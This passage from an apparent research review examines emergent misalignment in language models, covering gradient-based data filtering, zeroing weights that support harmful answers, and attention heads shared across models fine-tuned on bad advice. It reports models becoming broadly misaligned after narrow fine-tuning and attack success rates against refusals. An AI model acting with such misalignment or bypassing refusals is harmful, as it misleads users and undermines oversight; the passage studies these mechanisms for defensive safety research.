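| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 43.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |

The 86.5 percent for Mistral is high, but the figures before fine-tuning are close to chance. The alignment mostly appeared after the model had learned to misbehave, so it is weak evidence that a shared direction led the model to misbehave. After fine-tuning, the model also readily produces both insecure code and harmful answers, which could itself make their gradients similar. Comparing the code with the same model's harmless answers would test this. The result clearly failed to generalize to Qwen, where the figure was 24.7 percent and secure code scored higher than insecure code. Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks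 of layers to save computation, so their results can't show how the direction is distributed across the network.

The scores were still useful for choosing data. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples with a small model and removed the 20 percent whose gradients aligned most with unsafe answers. An automated attack succeeded 37 percent of the time against a Qwen model trained on the remaining data, compared with 47.7 percent for one trained on all the data. When a language model instead chose which 20 percent to remove based on content, the attack succeeded 47.3 percent of the time. But in a test on a Llama model, removing 40 percent by gradient did not help.

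In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) computed the first step that Adam would take when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, and on the same code framed as teaching material. Nadaf then calculated how much each step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer, relative to an aligned one, to questions unrelated to programming. The code without the teaching framing had the larger effect for 69 percent of the 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect that both versions shared.

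The controls show why the shared effect means little. The numbers below are cosines between each step and the direction that would make misaligned answers more likely.

| First training step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |

Insecure code was thousands of times more aligned with misbehavior than a random direction was, but harmless chat was even more aligned, so comparing insecure code with a random direction doesn't isolate the effect of intent. Only comparing two framings of the same code does, and the effect is small. The effect also didn't show up in behavior. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the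 time.

### Which weights does a harmful answer need?

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used gradients to find weights that a finished model relies on. They multiplied each weight by its average gradient over a set of harmful answers:

$$I_j = w_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}$$

To first order, setting the weight to zero changes the loss by $-I_j$, so a strongly negative score means that the weight supports harmful answers. In the two-weight model above, both weights have a score of −0.09, and setting either to zero raises the loss by 0.095. Unlike the raw gradient, the score shows that both weights are equally important.

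Orgad and colleagues set to zero the weights that were most important for harmful answers, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions. Zeroing about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to make the models produce far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks designed to bypass their refusals. The models mostly kept their other abilities. Zeroing the next most important weights, or random weights of similar size, didn't have this effect.

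Removing the weights found with requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Removing weights important for refusing left the ability to produce harmful answers intact. Refusal depended on a few neighboring layers, while producing harmful answers involved weights spread more widely.

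Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to emergent misalignment, fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. When they removed the selected weights before fine-tuning, the models still learned the narrow behavior but misbehaved less on other subjects. Removing weights found with one kind of advice often reduced the misbehavior caused by another. Removing the weights for ordinary harmful answers did not, so harmful answers and broad misbehavior seem to depend on different weights, even though they sound like one category.

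This is the strongest evidence here that gradients can be used to find parts of a network that matter for an abstract category. But a network also needs many other weights to produce a harmful answer, and it collapses if only the selected ones are kept. The selected weights aren't perfectly specific to harmful answers either, because the altered models also refused harmless finance questions more often. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained.

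### Where an update lands and where the network uses it

Nadaf also tested directly whether blocking a direction in the activations has the same effect as blocking it in the weight updates. To find the activation directions, Nadaf ran the original model on identical answers, preceded by instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and compared the activations. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions in different ways.

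| What was removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers (%) | Comparison run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The directions, from the activations | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| Random directions, from the activations | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| The directions, from the weight gradients | 26.6 | 26.7 |

Removing the directions from the activations prevented broad misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradients made no difference, possibly because a matrix can still produce a signal in these directions if other weight changes alter its input. The run with filtered gradients also trained fewer kinds of matrices, so the removal wasn't the only difference between the two runs. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all.

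Nadaf found that the fine-tuned models' weight changes were concentrated in directions largely unrelated to those taken from the activations. Blocking those weight directions during training reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. Mapping the activations would not have identified these weight directions.

Work on attention heads, which move information between tokens, shows more precisely where a network produces the behavior. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion weights on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 heads by how strongly each moved the activations towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

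Replacing the outputs of a copy's top five heads with those from the original model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for medicine, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the result was consistent across the copies.

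These heads are a location in the third sense. Haseeb and Tahir chose them by their effect on activations, not by how much training had changed their weights, so a head could rank highly just because it passes on a change made in an earlier layer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), also reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in partly the same directions for training questions and unrelated ones. That overlap helps explain how narrow training affects answers to unrelated questions, but training could have produced it by changing many different weights.
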